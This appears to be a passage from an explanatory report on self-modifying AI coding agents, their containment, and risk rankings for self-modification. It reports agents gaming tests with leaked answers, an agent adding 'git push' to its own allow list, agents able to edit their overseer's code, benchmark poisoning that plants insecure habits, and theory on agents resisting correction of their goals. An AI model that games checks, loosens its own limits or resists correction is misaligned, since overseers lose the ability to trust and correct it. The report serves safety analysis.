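Comparing attempts can narrow the search for a fault. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on six parts of the harness, and they share two of those parts. If one fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the shared parts. But the comparison would mislead if the failures had separate causes. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison has an advantage in a simplified model that assumes sound evidence.

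In their experiments, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the harness Qwen had developed.

### The Infinity Machine's acceptance test

The Infinity Machine works on research problems whose answers a program can check. Ganesan divides it into a "genome", which the agent can change, and a "kernel", which it can't. The kernel accepts a change to the genome only under these conditions:

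- The change affects at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
- Performance doesn't fall by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, either on the tasks used for improvement or on a separate set kept back for testing.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
- If performance rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews the change before it takes effect.

By the end of October 2026, only one self-written change had reached this test. The system had drawn four lessons from its earlier runs, such as not repeating searches already recorded in its notes. With these lessons, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the improvement tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the others. But the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change.

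The original genome therefore produced all of the system's research results, including four that Ganesan reports as advances on open problems in quantum information. Ganesan made the most important changes to the harness by hand, and concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Researchers on other projects may have had similar failures that they didn't report in such detail.

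### How far can a better harness take the same model?

In all five systems, the agent changes the harness but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The same model therefore makes every edit. A better harness can give it better tools, more relevant text to read and more chances to correct mistakes, but nothing the model learns lasts outside the harness.

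Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 30% of attempts, and the project's tests reliably show which attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a harness that allows three of them succeeds 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. If the model never solves the task, extra attempts don't help, and the harness would have to break the task into easier steps or supply information that the model lacks.

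These agents improve most easily when their first harness is poor. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both started with tools that overwrote whole files, and the first hyperagent couldn't answer in the right format. Robeyns and colleagues also tried SICA on hard mathematics and science questions, where its reasoning model already did well without a harness, and found little improvement. They suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's reasoning.

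A harness that helps one model may do little for another. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its SWE-bench harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that harness also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But its Polyglot harness, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The Mendel Gödel Machine's result is the best evidence here that the harness can matter a great deal, since the same Qwen model solved almost twice as many exercises. It doesn't show that the process could continue indefinitely, because an agent that already solves 93% of a benchmark has little left to gain on it, and someone would have to supply harder tasks.

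The model also limits the quality of the edits, because better tools help an agent carry out ideas but don't necessarily help it think of good ones. SICA's model struggled to come up with new, workable ideas, and a poor early idea, such as a fixation on keeping copies of open files, influenced later proposals.

Some other systems do train the model itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* lists several, including SSR, which gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified by training on problems it had set itself. Zhang and colleagues (2025) also suggest that a later version of their system could rewrite its own training program. Such a system could get past the limits of a fixed model, but it would be harder to inspect. Old code and old weights are equally easy to restore, but a programmer can read a changed editing tool line by line, while nobody can read new weights to find out what changed. Robeyns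 and colleagues therefore expect greater risks if a system updates its weights too, and consider watching what such a system does clearly inadequate on its own.

### How researchers contain the experiments

A self-modifying agent runs code that nobody has reviewed, so the Darwin Gödel Machine runs its agents in isolated containers with time limits. The agents can install packages from a local copy of the usual sources, but their shell has no internet access. An archive records every change and the earlier changes it built on, so the researchers can trace a problem to the edit that caused it and return to an earlier version. The researchers didn't use any of the resulting agents in real software projects.

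The Infinity Machine has the most detailed containment of the five:

- **Isolation:** each agent works in a fresh container with a read-only system disk and, by default, no network. Any outside data is also read-only.
- **Protected scoring:** the container doesn't include the scoring programs, the hidden tests or any credentials. The kernel runs each solution itself in a separate container and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.
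- **Limits on spending:** the kernel ends a run once it reaches its budget, normally $4.
- **Rollback:** the kernel keeps every version of the genome and can restore any of them.
- **Human review:** a person has to approve unusually large gains, presumably because a sudden jump may mean that the scoring is faulty.
- **No publishing:** agents can't release their results. Ganesan made every submission to an outside site.

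Ganesan decides what belongs in the kernel by asking whether the agent could use it to change its own grade. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had suggested a similar component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

SICA doesn't meet that condition. A second model checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel its work if it gets stuck or strays from the task. But the agent can edit this overseer's code, so it could weaken its own supervision, by accident or otherwise. People can also follow the agent's actions through a web page, but this helps only while somebody is watching.

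Scores can be wrong even when the scoring code is protected. Ganesan admits that two of the project's verifiers, the programs that check solutions, were exploitable for a full round before he fixed them, so agents could score well without solving the problem as intended. This problem recurs with self-modifying agents, and isolation does little to prevent it, because an agent only needs to submit a solution that the verifier wrongly accepts.

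A verifier can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one of the Infinity Machine's unattended runs, an agent chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The aim was to sort 31 inputs with fewer comparisons than the record of 180, but the agent reversed the scale, so fewer comparisons meant a lower score. The kernel's checks, an agent that audited the verifier and another that rechecked the final result all missed the mistake. It did no harm because the search found no record-breaking solution. If it had found one, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the final report.

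Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a container or read the hidden tests, but didn't search the logs systematically for them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine. These observations are reassuring about short experiments with narrow goals, but they don't show what an evolved agent would do with a network connection and real credentials.

Containers also don't screen an agent's inputs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) showed that a malicious benchmark can lead some self-modifying agents to write insecure code in later versions.

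### Agents that help build their successors

Companies use the AI agents they develop to write the agents' own code. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code has written much of the code for its own later versions, with human review. For example, a programmer might ask it to fix its file-search tool. The agent edits a copy of its code in a repository, and the fix affects users only after the company releases it.

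In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated Claude's contribution. Humans still supervise the work that counts as "led" by Claude.

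The 80% figure measures the amount of code rather than its importance. A person may write three sentences choosing an experiment, and Claude may then write 2,000 lines of code to run it. Claude would get credit for all the code, although the person made the most important decision. The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic works five times as fast, because people still must choose the tasks, check the results and correct mistakes.

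When a company's agent edits its own code, people oversee the changes, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a program chose the parent agents, ran the tests and admitted new agents for 80 rounds without anyone approving the edits. A reviewer at a company can reject a change that passes every test if it makes the product harder to understand or gives the agent access it doesn't need. People can also delay a release or abandon a project.

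That protection depends on how carefully the reviewers check the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as the number of pull requests grew. That doesn't show how Anthropic reviews its code, but any company whose agents write most of its code faces the same pressure to review less. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, the tests alone determine which changes are accepted, much as in the research systems.

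Unlike the experiments, the company's loop can also produce a new model. Anthropic's research and development includes work on its next models, so Claude can contribute to a successor with different weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine could only build a better harness around the same model. Each cycle takes much longer because the company has to train and test a new model, so people have more time to step in. They can read the training code that Claude wrote, but they have to judge the finished model mostly by testing it.

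## Why is self-modification ranked as the highest risk, and is the ranking sound?

The five permission tiers rank self-modification above production writes because a changed agent may do more harm later. But the research agents that rewrote their own code ran in containers, and their developers reported no damage outside the containers, while the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database hadn't changed itself. Published risk classifications only partly support the ranking.

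### Who ranks self-modification highest?

Three recent classifications address similar questions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes rules for who may use powerful AI systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers companies a method for scoring their own agents. The third is Amazon's AWS security matrix for agents, which *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises and criticises.

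| Classification | Place of production access | Place of self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| MAIAM | No level of its own, but authority over outside actions is the second-highest level of autonomy | In the highest level of autonomy, with acquiring resources and starting other agents |
| ARC | A category of its own for coding assistants, in the highest risk tier | None of the 12 scored dimensions |
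| AWS matrix, as Huang summarises it | None of the four scopes | None of the four scopes |

MAIAM comes closest to the order of the five tiers. However, its two highest levels of autonomy both push a system towards the strictest of three access tiers, so the distinction between them may make no practical difference.

Under ARC, each dimension gets a score from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. Liu and her co-authors chose this rule so that many low scores can't hide one serious danger. Long-term memory scores 3 on the persistence dimension, so an agent that keeps notes between sessions reaches the highest tier whether or not it can edit its own permissions. Tampering with a code editor's settings or an agent's rules file appears only in a checklist that doesn't affect the tier.

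The scores are judgements rather than measured accident rates. In one of ARC's examples, an agent that makes payments and purchases gets the lowest score for authority to act, although the scoring guide reserves the highest score for full authority over transactions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same agent differently.

The AWS scopes run from read-only work that a person starts to fully autonomous operation. Huang objects that this mixes what an agent can do with how independently it acts. He scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. An autonomous agent that can read and write gets 9, whether it edits a help page, a database of orders or its own permission file. However, he does list the danger that such an agent could disable its own oversight.

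Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification* gives the risk a separate entry in a catalogue, covering changes to an agent's code, configuration and memory. The company recommends write protection, version records and approval for every change. The separate entry means Pillar Security thinks the risk needs its own controls, but it doesn't mean the risk is worse than the others.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves, or to build new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. It came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western experts. The statement also sets red lines on power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception, but doesn't rank the five.

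It also leaves open what counts as approval. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, people approved the experiment as a whole but not the individual edits. A company whose staff read and merge an agent's changes to its own code would have a stronger case that those changes were approved.

The statement isn't law. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* later proposed that developers should have to show national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines.

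Existing rules are less specific. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Pillar Security links self-modification to Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, but that is the company's own reading.

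### A limit the agent can rewrite is no limit

The argument that applies most directly to today's products concerns permission settings:

1. A limit restricts an agent only if it still applies when the agent tries to cross it.
2. An agent that can edit the limit can remove it beforehand.
3. Therefore, a limit that the agent can edit doesn't restrict it.

The shop's agent did this when it moved `git push` to the "allow" list. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about O'Hara's access to a file.

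Researchers also have a reason to leave fewer parts of a system fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change how the system keeps its archive and chooses parents, but Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave that possibility to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* treats a fixed improvement procedure as a restriction on what a system can discover, and it credits later systems that removed this restriction with gains across several fields. If making more parts changeable improves results, someone will probably keep doing it.

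The best reply is to put the limit where the agent can't reach it. If the shop's owner gives her agent a credential that works only in staging, the agent can delete its whole permission file and still not get into production. The Infinity Machine's kernel and GitHub's protected branches work the same way. The argument supports keeping limits out of an agent's reach, but it doesn't show that an agent should never change any part of itself.

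This reply assumes that people look after the outer limits. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' public documents describe access controls and sandboxes in some detail but don't identify who writes and revises the policies these controls enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of small loosenings could pass even if nobody would have approved them all together. The researchers also found a named authority for expanding the use of an AI system but none for reducing it. Because the study relied on public documents, companies may have assigned these responsibilities without disclosing it.

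### Later versions inherit changes

A bad change to a file does its damage once, unless something copies it. A bad change to an agent can affect everything the agent produces afterwards:

1. Each version of a self-modifying agent builds the next one.
2. A flaw in one version can pass to the next, even after its original cause has gone.
3. Therefore, one bad change can affect all later versions and all their work.

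The classic example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor, a hidden way in, whenever it compiles the login program. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code and adds the trick to the new compiler. A programmer can read the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong and recompile it, but the new compiler will still contain the trick. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking source code protects anyone who uses untrusted code.

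Roesner and Kohno tested whether something similar can happen to self-modifying agents. They let SICA, Hyperagents and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine improve themselves on contaminated benchmarks, which are sets of practice tasks designed to teach a bad habit. The habit was writing code that fetches web pages without checking that the website is genuine. They then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each.

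After evolving on the contaminated tasks, SICA and Hyperagents wrote the insecure code in all 30 solutions in every run, but they never did after evolving on clean tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to influence. Its standard instructions are to look for general improvements, and the researchers saw an effect only after changing them. Even then, agents using Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions, while those using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Sonnet 4.5 did write insecure code in the other two systems, so the harness mattered as well as the model.

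The researchers then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other tasks.

| Tasks in the second stage | Darwin Gödel Machine, with changed instructions | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated tasks again | 29 of 30 solutions insecure | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security tasks, with one on this flaw | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
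| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Clean tasks didn't help because they gave the agents no reason to drop the habit. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the flaw made a large difference, and only Hyperagents removed the harmful instruction altogether. The results come from one agent per system, so the exact figures mean little, but they confirm that a flaw can remain after its cause is gone.

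One weakness in the comparison with Thompson's compiler is that his trick is invisible in the source code, while the contaminated agents carried theirs in readable instructions and tools. Roesner and Kohno say ordinary security checks would easily find this flaw, though an attacker might choose a subtler one. Someone who knows which earlier version was clean can also restore it. Even the compiler problem may have a solution, since a reader's note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure in a doctoral dissertation.

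Inherited flaws aren't unique to agents that rewrite their own code, either. Agents in the EVOMAL study copied harmful code from one saved skill to the next. A faulty library can also spread through many ordinary programs, although most libraries, unlike self-modifying agents, don't produce their own next version.

### Selection by a score rewards gaming it

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep or build on changes according to test results:

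1. The system favours changes that raise its score.
2. Any test measures good work imperfectly, so some changes raise the score without improving the work.
3. Therefore, the system will tend to favour those changes too.

Selecting edits by score can make a rare problem common. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits. 98 are legitimate and raise its score by at most five points, while the other two exploit a fault in the test and raise the score by ten. A system that keeps the best-scoring edit will always keep one of those two.

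Roesner and Kohno accidentally discovered a case of gaming. The set-up for one kind of coding test had left the answers where the agents could reach them, and in some early runs of Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The researchers closed the gap and told the system's developers, who confirmed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code had the same gap. The published scores of both systems may still be right, because those experiments used older models that may never have looked for the answers. But the case suggests that a test that is safe with one model can be unsafe with a more capable one.

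A harmful change can also survive a warning if it scores well. In SICA, three models review each proposed change to the agent. In the experiments with contaminated tasks, they approved the harmful instructions. In one run, the agent described its instruction as bad security practice and proposed limiting it, but their reviews called only for simpler wording. The original instruction stayed because it led to passing scores.

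Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the first harmful change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail the tests. Half of the resulting solutions were insecure. In the next round it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single experiment, but it supports a veto that ignores test scores.

Designers can reduce gaming without giving up self-modification. According to its developers, the Darwin Gödel Machine tells agents to propose general improvements so that they don't specialise in the test. That instruction also made the system harder to contaminate, although nobody had written it for security. Hidden tests and human review of large gains, both of which the Infinity Machine uses, also help.

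Agents that don't modify themselves can also game tests. Sonnet 4.5 found the leaked answers while solving a task, not while editing its code. Self-modification adds the danger that the system will preserve the behaviour and build on it. That danger doesn't arise when the shop's agent edits one line of its settings, because no test decides whether the line stays. This argument supports a high ranking for automated evolution, but not for every edit an agent makes to itself.

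### Goals may shift, or the agent may defend them

The last argument comes from theory about much more capable agents:

1. An agent that can change itself could change its goals, or it could act to protect them.
2. If it changes them, it may stop doing what its designers wanted.
3. If it protects them and they were wrong from the start, it will resist correction.
4. Therefore, self-modification could make an agent harder to control in either case.

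In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves and preserve their goals unless their designers prevent it. A chess program whose goal is to win has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version with a different goal would win fewer games. Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would seek to change their goals.

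Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They describe an agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each situation a value between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the total

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

Here *u*₁ is the value now, *u*₂ is the value at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

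In the paper's example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives every situation the value 1. Suppose it expects an average value of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, for a total of 6. If it changes its goal, it will have no reason to play well, and its play will be worth only 0.1 per step by its original goal. These numbers are invented, but the three types of agent come from the paper.

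| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it changes its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how the change will affect its actions | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

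A rational agent will therefore leave its goals unchanged if it foresees how a modification would alter its later behaviour and judges the results by its current goals. It may still change itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options.

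The proof applies only to an agent that starts out choosing perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information it receives. The chess agent would refuse to change its goal, but it might still alter the chess program to always report a win.

An agent that meets the condition protects whatever goal it has, good or bad. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn better goals over time, it may modify itself so that it no longer learns.

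Today's coding agents don't work like this. The shop's agent has no utility function that it could open and edit. Its behaviour comes from its instructions and the model's weights, and it can't change the weights by editing a settings file. Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents clever enough to find unexpected ways of modifying themselves might still be some time off. Of their three types, the ignorant agent is the most useful comparison for now, because an agent that saves a false note in its memory may have failed to consider how the note will affect its later work.

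### Frozen weights, version control and ordinary updates

An agent can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. The shop's agent needed only one changed line, and all the agents that learned to write insecure code had fixed weights. Most self-modifying agents can't change their model, which limits how capable they can become. This is a good objection to predictions of runaway improvement, but a weaker one to the ranking. The objection is also weaker inside AI companies, where agents help to build new models. Carlucci and colleagues consider loss of control especially acute where an AI system can write to its developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the programs that train and test it.

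Version control also makes most changes to an agent's code easy to reverse. But someone has to notice the problem first, and restoring a file doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. Suppose the shop's owner takes 30 days to discover that her agent, which runs 20 sessions a day, has loosened its permissions. She can restore the settings file in seconds, but she then has 600 sessions to check. Carlucci and colleagues therefore define control partly by time, saying that people have lost it if they can't reverse or stop an AI system's changes before serious harm occurs.

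A third objection is that all software changes, and few people are alarmed when browsers and operating systems update themselves every few weeks. But people usually write those updates, and others test and approve them before release. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a claim that the program is clean. An agent's change to itself is much like any other update if a person reviews it, tests it and can withdraw it. The objection fails when the change takes effect without that review. The Beijing statement makes the same distinction, forbidding self-improvement only without human approval and help.

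### Worst case and record

The most serious objection to the ranking is that nearly all the documented losses had causes other than self-modification. In most of the reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues analysed, agents had overwritten or deleted files. PocketOS and Replit's customer lost databases when agents ran ordinary commands. The evidence on self-modification comes mostly from experiments, and Carlucci and colleagues note that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system.

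If the tiers ranked changes by past damage, self-modification would come near the bottom. That ranking would help someone decide which accident to prepare for this week. The shop's owner is much more likely to lose files to a bad clean-up command than to an agent that rewrites its harness, so she should set up backups first.

But the record is a poor guide to rare disasters. Far more people use agents to edit files than to evolve new agents, so file damage would dominate the reports even if each self-modification were riskier. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1 in 100 runs of a system ended in disaster, 300 runs in a row would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding one.

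The reports may also miss some cases, because they describe the damage rather than every change that led to it. If an agent loosened a rule on Monday and deleted a folder on Friday, the user would probably report only the deletion. Loosened checks are a common cause of failures, but in the cases that Zhong and colleagues counted, the user had loosened them by approving all actions in advance.

Ranking by worst case gives a different order. A production command can do only what its credential allows, while a change to the agent's permissions can lead to any action that the old rules blocked, in every later session. If those actions include production commands, the worst result of the permission change is at least as bad as that of a single command, and it may happen many times.

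Ranking self-modification as the highest risk is sound for agents that can change both their own settings and production systems, but it exaggerates the danger for agents without production access. An agent on a laptop with no production credentials can't damage a production system by editing its own settings. At worst, the edit lets it damage whatever the user's account can reach, which makes the edit about as dangerous as a lasting change to host files.

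### When editing a copy is safer than a production command

An edit to an agent's code is also harmless until something runs the edited code. Suppose the shop's agent edits a copy of its own harness in a container with no network connection or credentials, and the owner deletes the container afterwards. The worst likely result is wasted computing time. If the agent instead sends one wrong command to the live database, customers may lose their orders.

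To illustrate with invented figures, if half of the edits to the copy are bad and each bad one wastes £5, the average loss is £2.50 per edit. If one production command in 1,000 destroys orders worth £50,000, the average loss is £50 per command. That is 20 times the average loss from an edit, even though an edit is 500 times more likely to go wrong.

The edit stays safer only under three conditions:

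- The copy can't reach other systems, secrets or the tests that judge it.
- The agent that does real work doesn't load anything from the copy.
- Nobody puts the new version into use without checking it.

If the owner installs the new version on her laptop, the second condition no longer holds. The new version then has access to her files and passwords, and its flaws can affect every later task. She should therefore give the agent plenty of freedom while it edits the copy, and check the result most carefully before she installs it.
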